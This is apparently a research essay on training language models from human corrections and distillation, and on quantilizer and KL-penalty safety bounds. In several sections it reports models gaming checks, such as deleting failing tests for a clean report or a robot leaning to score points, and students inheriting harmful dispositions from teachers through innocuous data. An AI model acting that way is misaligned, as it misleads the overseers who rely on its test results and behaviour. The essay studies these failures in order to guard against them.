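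Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten stays from trained and untrained models. In eight of the ten cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. Training only on grounded edits produced summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases. Also removing edits that reflected personal preferences lowered this to six. The tagger was bad at identifying those preferences, agreeing with experts on only 13 of 25 edits. It was more reliable about grounding, with 78% agreement for Gemma's summaries.

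The experiment may overstate the problem, because MIMIC-III lacks some of the notes the clinicians had, so some well-supported facts look ungrounded. But Jeong and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy when they trained on the clinicians' original summaries, which involved no drafts. Hidden information is therefore a problem for behavior cloning in general. Replacing edits with unaided human writing would remove the anchoring effect but not this problem.

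Filtering moves the text back toward the model's draft, because reversing an edit restores the model's words. The filtered text still doesn't show what a clinician would have written with only the model's information, such as a remark that a result is missing. Where possible, it would be better to give the model the missing records, since it could then learn to make the edit.

### Copying an expert who has hidden information

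*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the general problem with a small game. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The learner sees many of these games but is never told where the prize is.

When the learner plays, it copies the expert's frequencies and opens each box half the time. That is the best it can do. The trouble starts with what it infers next. In every game it has seen, the opened box held the prize, so if it opens box 1, it calculates as follows:

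- Probability that the prize is in box 1, given that box 1 was opened = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The learner is now certain that it will win. This calculation is right when the expert opens the box, because the expert's choice is evidence of what the expert knows. But the learner gets no new information from its own choice, so the probability should have stayed at ½. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. To avoid it, a learner has to treat its own actions as interventions, meaning it can learn from their effects but not from the fact that it chose them.

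Medical notes can go wrong in the same way. In the training data, "potassium high" always came from a real test, and a treatment plan often followed. A model that has made up a high result is therefore likely to recommend treatment next. Unfamiliar text doesn't explain this kind of compounding error, because the note looks entirely normal.

DAgger's way of collecting labels can correct the delusion. Suppose the players have to name the box twice before opening it. In the expert's games, the second answer always repeats the first, so a cloned learner guesses once and then repeats its guess with full confidence. With DAgger, the learner gives the first answer and the expert labels the second. After the learner says "box 1", the expert's label is "box 1" half the time and "box 2" otherwise. Training on these labels teaches the learner that its own first answer is not evidence of which box is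 correct.

A live correction of a medical note could have the same effect. If a clinician took over just after the model made up a potassium result, they would point out that there was no such test, and the model would learn not to rely on that line. The model can't learn this from an edited draft, because the draft no longer contains the false result.

Even DAgger doesn't show the learner where the prize is, and an expert's label may contain facts that the learner can't see. The clinician who writes "there was no such test" might also add a real result from a different test. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knows, which is another reason to give a model the records its editors use.

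A teacher model that sees the solution to a problem is also an expert with hidden information, and its student might learn to jump to steps that only someone who knew the answer would take. To test how much the hidden answer contributes, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) instead showed the teacher a worked solution to a different problem in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*. Students of this teacher had the highest average accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three mathematics competitions and three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28% to 56%, compared with 45% when its teacher saw the actual solution.

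The content of the example still mattered, since replacing math problems with physics problems led to much lower accuracy and repetitive text. But in these experiments the teacher didn't need to be given the answer. A worked example changed how it reasoned, and the student could learn that way of reasoning without needing information it couldn't obtain itself.

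## Does the trained model end up close to people, to its teacher or to its earlier self?

Suppose the labels had none of these faults. For every prefix that a student writes, the training data would show how often people would choose each possible next token, given only what the student knows. An identity about the KL between whole texts shows what training on such data could achieve:

- Reverse KL between whole texts = average, over texts the student writes, of (reverse KL at token 1 + reverse KL at token 2 + …)

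The identity holds because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn a product into a sum. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) use this sum in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* to measure how far a student is from its teacher.

The average is taken over the student's own prefixes, which are the states where DAgger collects labels. If the student matches people at every one of these prefixes, every term is zero, so the total KL is zero and the two distributions are identical. The student would then write "7 × 12 = 74" exactly as often as people do. It would reach the same states as people, and model-shaped states would occur only earlier in training.

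This requires labels both before and after a mistake, and DAgger collects both. Overrides and edited drafts mostly lack labels after the mistake. A person who takes over after the model writes "74" supplies only those later labels, which don't make the model any less likely to write "74". Anchoring can also pull an edit towards the model's own words.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* points out that on-policy distillation also ignores part of the gradient of this sum, because it treats the student's texts as fixed. This matters only if the student doesn't bring the sum to zero.

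### When learning is incomplete

Suppose people start a certain programming task by deleting a failing test 1% of the time. After training, the student still does so 5% of the time, but from then on it behaves exactly as a person would. Only the first step adds to the sum:

- 0.05 × ln (0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln (0.95 / 0.99) = 0.080 − 0.039 = 0.041

The total KL divergence is about 0.04 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Yet five times as many of the student's texts as people's pass through the state with the deleted test, 50 in a thousand instead of ten. Comparing what people and the student do next from that state would show no difference.

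Small differences like this add up when the same choice recurs within a task. If a task offers 20 independent chances to delete a test, a person would delete at least one in 18% of tasks and the student in 64%.

A student may not fully match the source of its labels because it lacks the knowledge behind them. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) compared two teachers, one with a new skill and one with new facts. All four students learned the skill. The share of their texts that were exactly right rose from near zero to above 95%, and the reverse KL fell towards zero. With the teacher that had new facts, no student got more than about 30% of its texts exactly right, and the KL levelled off above zero. The remaining gap was mostly at the digits that depended on a fact the student had not learned. There, the teacher concentrated its probability on one digit,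 while the student spread its probability over several. A student trained on human labels would have the same problem wherever people know something it does not.

Training can also favor the wrong student, because DAgger and on-policy distillation compare possible students on prefixes that earlier versions of the student wrote, while the identity measures each student on its own prefixes. Liu and colleagues prove that this can leave training stuck with a bad student. The following example, with invented numbers, has the same structure as their proof. People again take the odd first step 1% of the time, and there are two possible students.

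| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it takes the odd step | 50% | 1% |
| Divergence from people at the first step | 1.61 | 0 |
| Divergence from people after the odd step | 0 | 10 |
| Total on its own texts | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| Total on A's texts | 1.61 | 5.00 |

B is 16 times closer to people than A is, because it rarely gets into the state that it handles badly. But if training starts with A, half of the texts pass through that state, so B looks worse and training stays with A. The trained model would then behave well in states typical of model-written text, but it would also keep producing them.

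Liu and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to prefixes that a candidate would rarely write itself. Multiplying B's loss after the odd step by 0.01/0.50, or 0.02, lowers its total from 5 to the correct 0.10. The problem arises only if no available student combines B's first step with A's recovery. A large network may well be able to learn both.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a student can reach the best possible guarantee for reverse KL by training on the teacher's own texts, so it can end up close to its teacher without training on its own states. But their method needs the probability that the teacher gave each token, which human writers can't supply.

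### From the teacher to people

When a teacher model replaces the person, the sum measures how far the student is from the teacher. Whether the student is also close to people depends on how close the teacher is to them. To bound the student's distance from people by adding the student-teacher and teacher-people distances, we need a measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL does not.

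Total variation distance does. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two writers give to any set of texts, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). It obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

- Distance from student to people ≤ distance from student to teacher + distance from teacher to people

Suppose people delete the failing test 1% of the time, the teacher 3% and the student 5%, and all three behave alike otherwise.

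| | Student to teacher | Teacher to people | Sum of the two | Student to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Reverse KL | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

The distance between the student and people equals the sum of the two gaps when measured by total variation, but is more than twice the sum when measured by reverse KL. A developer who found both gaps small under reverse KL could therefore wrongly conclude that the student is close to people.

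The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit on the student's distance from people. If the teacher is 0.3 from people and the student is 0.1 from the teacher, the student is between 0.2 and 0.4 from people. As the student imitates the teacher more closely, its distance from people approaches the teacher's distance of 0.3.

A small KL guarantees a small total variation distance, because the distance is at most the square root of half the KL. But KL adds up over a text, and once it passes 2 nats this limit exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it rules nothing out. For long texts, it is more useful to compare how often a specific event occurs, such as deleting a test.

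### A teacher that imperfectly copies a known original

Nobody can calculate the probability that people would write a given text, so the distance from teacher to people is usually unknown. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, therefore used a third model in place of people, a T5 "oracle" with 3 billion parameters whose texts were correct by definition. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models.

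Tiapkin and colleagues first trained the teacher and the student on a set of the oracle's texts. They then trained the student on the teacher's next-token probabilities, with up to 50 passes through the prompts. On prompts kept out of training, they measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle. They call it teacher hacking when the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the oracle. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, the student would also stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts.

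Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained on a fixed set of texts written by the teacher. In the main test, a 250-million-parameter student learned to summarize news from an 800-million-parameter teacher. At first the student moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle, but later it moved away from the oracle while still approaching the teacher. The first one to three passes through the data did no harm, so a developer who stops early may never see the problem.

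With fresh texts for each batch, the student kept getting closer to both the teacher and the oracle. This happened whether the teacher or the student wrote the texts, so the student's own states were not essential. Tiapkin and colleagues credit the variety of the data. When they used fewer prompts with more texts for each, keeping the total number of texts constant, teacher hacking got worse in summarization and instruction following, though hardly at all in translation. When a tenth of the batches were fresh texts from the student, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and when half were fresh, teacher hacking disappeared.

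But fresh data could not make up for what the teacher had failed to learn. In the best summarization runs, the student ended much closer to the teacher (about 7 nats) than to the oracle (about 17 nats).

Training on fresh student text can also fail. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, one student occasionally wrote badly flawed answers before training, and its teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored them favorably. On-policy distillation made these answers more common until performance collapsed. Excluding them from training allowed the student to recover, and starting from a student with fewer such flaws avoided the collapse. Similarly, in the repetitive loops that Yu and colleagues studied, the student's own fresh text produced agreement with the teacher but no better reasoning.

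### The starting model as a third point of reference

Training also moves a student away from the model it started as. If that model resembled people in some respect, staying close to it preserves the resemblance. Developers mostly study this movement away as "catastrophic forgetting", where a model loses old abilities while learning a new task.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents and then distilled it from the original model, using general chat requests unrelated to the documents as prompts. The full results also show what happened to the model's knowledge of the company.

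| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost behavior, and the model's knowledge of the company rose. The chat data in the third row came from the original model, but neither chat alone nor any mixture of chat and documents fully preserved the original score.

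This seems odd, because a model that trains on its own samples already matches them on average. Thinking Machines suggests that each small batch differs a little from the model's true probabilities, so training on it shifts the model slightly. The samples then no longer come from the current model, and the error grows. A fixed teacher prevents this because the student always trains toward the same target.

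Other research suggests that training a model on its own text changes it less than training it on fixed answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on fixed answers. For the same gain on the new task, the model lost much less of its old ability with reinforcement learning. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL between the original and trained models on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% with language models.

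Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question with "84" 30% of the time, with "eighty-four" 10% of the time and wrongly the rest of the time. Rewarding every right answer removes the wrong ones and keeps "84" and "eighty-four" in their original proportion, so the model now gives them 75% and 25% of the time. This is the smallest change that makes the model always right, with a KL of 0.92 from the original. Fine-tuning on an expert who always writes "eighty-four" makes the model just as accurate, but with a KL of 2.30.

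Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in larger models. When Llama 3.1 8B learned an arithmetic game by fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, it gained 25 points on the game and lost 36 on other tasks. With reinforcement learning it gained 60 and lost nothing. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most tests, so the penalty did not explain why the model kept its old abilities. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the starting model still caused forgetting, but collecting new answers before each pass through the data largely prevented it. KL from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in these experiments.

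How close a distilled model stays to its earlier self can depend much more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, than on whether the student or its teacher writes the training text. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* gave 1-billion-parameter Llama students the same teachers and varied only who wrote the text, the direction of the KL and the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Where it mattered who wrote the text, the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting.

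These findings are compatible if the training target matters more than the source of the text. Reinforcement learning rewards any right answer, so a model can keep the ones it already tends to give. A teacher sets a single target, and the student moves towards it no matter who wrote the prefix. An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on texts from a model trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself, because the target was already close to the starting model.

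By the same reasoning, the kind of correction people make should affect where the model ends up. An annotator who accepts every adequate action and replaces only the bad ones gives feedback much like a reward for right answers, so the model can keep its own approach wherever it is good enough. Training on such data should leave the model closer to its earlier self than training on demonstrations would, but no closer to what the annotator would have done unaided.

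### What a teacher passes on besides the task

A student can also come to resemble its teacher in ways nobody intended. The identity at the start of this section covers only the prompts used in training, so it doesn't predict how the student will behave on others. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait. Most early experiments trained students on text the teacher had written, but several from 2026 show that a trait can also transfer when the teacher only scores the student's own text.

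In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then trained students, which started from the same original model as the teachers, on harmless prompts about other subjects. With Llama 3.1 8B, 6.7% of the original model's answers were coherent but harmful, compared with 83.3% of the teachers' answers. The share was 67.2% for students trained by on-policy distillation and 57.6% for students fine-tuned on the teachers' texts.

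In another model, Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues removed harmful student texts before each update, and the students ended up just as harmful. This suggests that the harm did not come from the teacher encouraging harmful texts that the students occasionally wrote. The choice of prompts had a larger effect. When the Llama students trained on math problems instead, their share of harmful answers reached only 24.5%, even though each pass used more than six times as many samples. An aligned teacher also brought harmful students back close to their original behavior.

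A harmless preference can pass from teacher to student just as easily. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), each teacher had a favorite animal, and each student had the same base model as its teacher. After on-policy distillation on about 5,000 of its own texts, every student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than a comparison student did.

A teacher's traits can transfer to a student even when the two start from different models. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to risk harming people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions then scored answers to ordinary knowledge questions written by students with different base models. The table shows how often each student later chose to avoid harm when doing so had a downside.

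| Teacher that scored the answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Unmodified | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 35.8% | 42.5% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is 7 points for one student and 9 for the other. When the students trained on the teachers' own texts, the differences were 28 and 23 points, so on-policy training passed on less of the disposition here. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also found that on-policy training with reverse KL transferred less of a teacher's incidental style. If a student seldom writes in that style, the teacher has few chances to reward it. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, however, on-policy training passed on more than fine-tuning did, perhaps because their students shared a starting model with their teachers.

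The rest of Tang and Yen's evidence comes from off-policy training, where it is easier to look for the source of the effect. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions, often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of training reduced the difference between students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. A difference also remained after another model paraphrased the teachers' answers. Later training on human safety preferences made the students more cautious, but the harm-accepting teacher's student was still less cautious than an unmodified teacher's student. The effect was weaker and less consistent with Mistral teachers.

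Reading the training data may not reveal such a disposition. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), another off-policy experiment, a teacher with an unsafe bias produced the training texts, and a filter removed the unsafe examples. Students still acquired the bias, even though the remaining actions were more cautious than an ordinary model's.

These results may also apply to human edits, which Tang and Yen did not test. If a full paraphrase leaves the disposition in place, an editor who changes a tenth of the words may leave it there too. A student that trains on edited drafts from another model could then acquire some of that model's dispositions along with the corrections. Asking people to edit the student's own drafts avoids this risk because no second model is involved.

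## Can a model trained on corrections stand in for human behaviour in a safety guarantee?

How closely a model matches human behavior matters for safety because human behavior has a track record. Nobody can list every way an office assistant might do serious harm, but people have done office work for a long time, and we know roughly how often it ends in disaster. If a model acts as those people would, their record applies to it too, even for harms nobody thought to list. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives this as the main advantage of an AI that copies its user, since it "never does anything you wouldn't do".

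A model that copied people exactly would be no better at the job than they are. Developers therefore start from a model that imitates people and then select for higher scores on some measure of success. How far people's track record still applies to the resulting model depends on how developers select and how closely the original model imitated people.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a way of selecting actions that has a simple guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer picks a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected score. The base distribution might be actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer then picks at random from the best tenth of what people would do.

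Suppose each action also has a cost, zero or more, which the score may leave out. The guarantee takes two lines to derive:

- Probability of picking *a* ≤ base(*a*) / q
- Expected cost = sum over *a* of (probability of picking *a* × cost of *a*) ≤ (base's expected cost) / q

The first line holds because the quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the probability and scales it up by 1/q. The second line holds for any such cost, so nobody has to know in advance what the cost is. If people cause a disaster in one task out of 1,000, and the disaster has a cost of 1, their expected cost is 0.001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. A program that maximizes the score has no such limit, because the highest-scoring action may be one that people take once in a million tasks.

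This bound has to count every harm without subtracting any benefits. Suppose half of people's decisions have a hidden benefit of 10 and half have a hidden harm of 10. The average effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select only the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which matters for a model that makes a choice at every token. If a program picks from the top half at each of 100 tokens, each choice can double the probability of a particular harmful text, so the text can become 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. A program can avoid this by selecting among whole texts. If it writes ten drafts and keeps the best, any given text becomes at most ten times as likely, because it has only ten chances to appear.

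### KL-regularized training

Language model developers usually limit selection in a different way. They use reinforcement learning to maximize the following quantity, where *k* sets the strength of the penalty:

- Average score − *k* × (reverse KL from the base distribution)

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, say that all the leading language models of the time were trained with a KL penalty, using a purely predictive model as the base. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that this penalty belongs to the same family as quantilization. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, while the KL penalty limits the average logarithm of that ratio.

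KL divergence is an average, so a limit on it allows much larger increases in the probability of rare events than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 has a KL of 2.3 nats from its base, and it can raise a 0.1% chance of disaster to 1% at most. Another policy with the same KL could raise that chance to 43% if the disaster scored highly.

The KL penalty keeps an action's probability at zero if the base model never takes that action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance would be worse, because the optimizer would move as much probability as the limit allowed to the highest-scoring action, even if the base model never took it.

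How well the penalty works also depends on the errors in the score, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base, because a small chance of producing a hugely overrated text raises the average score a lot and the KL only a little. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the result is mainly a warning about future reward models.

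### Replacing people with an imitator

Nobody can draw thousands of samples of human behavior on demand, so in practice the base is a model trained to imitate people. Let d be the total variation distance between this imitator and people, and let C be the largest possible cost. The imitator's expected cost can exceed people's by at most dC, so the bound becomes:

- Quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (human cost + dC) / q

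The next table keeps the human cost at 0.001, C at 1 and q at 0.1.

| Distance d between imitator and people | Limit on the quantilizer's expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 |

An imitator that differs from people by only 0.01 raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.11. The limit in the last row is useless because the cost can't exceed 1. Once d reaches q, the imitator's mistakes could make up all of the top tenth.

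For long texts, d is unlikely to be small. If a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something no person would write there, d is 0.63 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every difference from human behaviour as a disaster that scores well. A model that writes "four" where people write "4" may differ greatly from them by this measure without being more dangerous. But developers would need a list of harms to count only the dangerous differences, and copying people was appealing because it didn't require one.

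*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers cloned from human play in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but scored points for leaning forward, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the real goal in all three tasks, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. In a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of the proof, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that learning errors can break the guarantee, because the program has only a sample of human play and learns to copy the top fraction of it imperfectly.

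### How an optimizer can exploit an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is much weaker when the base policy is an imitator of people. Suppose people never delete a certain log file, but the imitator does so 1% of the time. The forward KL from people to the imitator is only 0.01, so the imitator looks almost perfect. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no KL penalty, even though its reverse KL from people is infinite because it sometimes deletes the file.

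In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor must assign some probability to actions the person would never take, because it lacks the data to rule them out. The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns a very high reward. Both fit the data so far equally well, so if the variant takes 20 more bits to describe, an ideal predictor still gives it about a millionth of the original's weight. An optimizer can then behave like the variant for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More human data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

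The proof concerns an idealized predictor that nobody could run, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also experimented with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Mixtral generated conversations between a teacher and a student. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the teacher, with a reward based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

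With 20 nats of KL, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too. The classifier rated this silence as neutral, and short exchanges left room for more rewards. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, because Mixtral itself would then predict more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction with moderate success.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, training can make a behaviour routine even if Mixtral would produce it in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher's behaviour was further from people's than from Mixtral's. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher in 85% of comparisons with the teacher trained on a 10-nat budget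 and 89% with the one trained on 20 nats. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences, so a low KL per token is little reassurance.

The experiment covers one task and six trained teachers. It supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior that an imitator has not ruled out. The full argument also depends on the highest-reward behavior usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

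The danger here comes from optimizing on top of an imitator. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and rejects them all.

### What corrections add to the guarantee

Corrections can reduce an imitator's uncertainty in the situations that matter. If annotators had labeled conversations in which the teacher fell silent, the imitator would have learned that people reply. But these conversations became common only after reinforcement learning, so annotators would have seen few of them in the original model's output. Annotators would have to correct the optimized model's output, and do so again after each round of optimization.

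Corrections can also reduce d by teaching a model to recover from mistakes that people sometimes make too. Suppose people write a wrong product in 1% of solutions and always fix it, while a model makes the mistake equally often but fixes it only half the time. Then d is 0.005, and labels that show what to do after the mistake can reduce it to zero.

If people would never make the mistake, recovery leaves d unchanged, because the run already differs from anything a person would do. It can still reduce the harm that follows, and a modified bound can take account of this. Suppose a model acts exactly as people do except in a share *m* of its runs, where it enters model-shaped states, and that those runs have an average cost of *r*:

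- Quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (human cost + *m* × *r*) / q

If *m* is 0.01 and we know nothing about *r*, we have to assume the worst case, where *r* is 1, and the limit is again 0.11. If training on corrections lowers *r* to 0.05, the limit falls to 0.015.

Developers can't get *r* from the human record, however, because the cost of 0.001 describes people who did the whole task themselves. It doesn't show how well those people would advise an agent that has already rewritten 400 files in a way they would never have chosen. Developers have to measure *r* by testing the trained model in such states, and they can count only the harms they can recognize. Where recoverability is low, *r* may stay high no matter how good the advice is.

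Selection can also make these states much more common. With q at 0.1, runs that make up 1% of the imitator's output can make up 10% of the quantilizer's. This will happen if the odd states score well, and some probably do, since an agent that deletes a failing test, for example, gets a clean test report. The bound already allows for this increase, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can raise the share further and can concentrate on whichever of these states the corrections covered worst.

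### Actions a learner cannot follow through

*Against mimicry* raises the more basic problem that a learner may be unable to do what the person does. In Arbital's example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds, and the pile collapses in 5% of attempts. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse just as a person does. By many measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Always failing gives it a reverse KL from the person of 3.0 nats, whereas any chance of stacking slowly makes the KL infinite, because the person never stacks slowly.

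Selecting for success does not easily fix such an imitator. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do, so it usually fails when it imitates them. If one in 10,000 of its imitations is a correct solution, a quantilizer needs q at about 0.0001 to succeed reliably. The upper limit on the quantilizer's cost is then 10,000 times the imitator's cost.

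As a remedy, Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the person do the task in a way the AI can copy. Hugh, the human, always completes the task but tries to make his work look like the AI's. For example, he could teach a robot to stack blocks by stacking them slowly himself. Arthur, the AI, tries to make his work look like Hugh's. Eva, a second AI, guesses which of them did the work. If Eva can tell success from failure, Arthur can fool her reliably only by succeeding.

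In everyday use, Arthur, the AI, would work alone, and the system would occasionally pause before one of his actions. Hugh, the human, would then study the situation and choose an action without seeing Arthur's proposal, which avoids the anchoring effect. Hugh's choice is a human label for a state the AI reached, as in DAgger.

The method can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can do in a similar way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. The method also changes the human behavior that the guarantee relies on. Someone who works in an unusual way for the AI's benefit may make unusual mistakes, so the cost of 0.001 would need measuring again.

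### Asking before acting

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and lets the person choose with the remaining probability.

| | Archive the file | Delete the file | Ask the person |
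|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 of the person | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Model 2 of the person | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| Imitator | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

The imitator never deletes the file by itself, because one plausible model predicts that the person never would. If one of the models in the set is exactly right, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. dC then drops out of the quantilizer bound, and the limit for actions the system chooses itself returns to 0.01. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL. A policy's KL from this kind of base is at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second.

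Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, and that events which would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely. They ran a small simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantee fails if none of the models describes the person correctly, and a real person is unlikely to match any program exactly. The method also takes too much computation for language models. A group of ordinary models might approximate the method, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

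Still, the method suggests a better use of human time than correcting finished work. A request for help, like an override, lets the person act before a mistake takes effect. This keeps the system out of states that people would not reach, so records of their own behaviour remain relevant.

### Human-like or acceptable to people

Developers could build a base distribution from whatever people find acceptable, rather than from copies of what people do. A robot that stacks blocks slowly is a poor copy of a person, but most people would be happy with its work. Similarly, the eye surgeon accepted a draft that said one week, though the surgeon would have said two.

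Edits, accepted proposals and overrides suit this second aim better because they record where a person objected. The quantilizer bound holds for any base distribution, so it applies here too. If A is the expected cost of output that people have approved, and d is now the trained model's distance from that output, the bound becomes (A + dC) / q, which no longer depends on the model's distance from unaided human behavior.

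This base could give a stronger guarantee even if approved output is more dangerous than human work. Editors usually keep most of a draft, so a model may learn the edited version of its own output quite accurately. Suppose A is 0.005, five times the value for human work, but d is 0.001. The limit is then 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the imitator at a distance of 0.01 from human behaviour.

But A depends on how well the reviewers do their job. The oncologists who edited GPT-4's replies kept most of its content, and reviewers like them may let through mistakes they would never have made themselves. Selecting for high scores then favors any of those mistakes that score well. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 200 approved outputs leads to disaster, developers would need about 600 independent cases without a disaster. That test would miss any harm that takes years to appear, whereas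 people have done most of these jobs long enough for such harms to have appeared.
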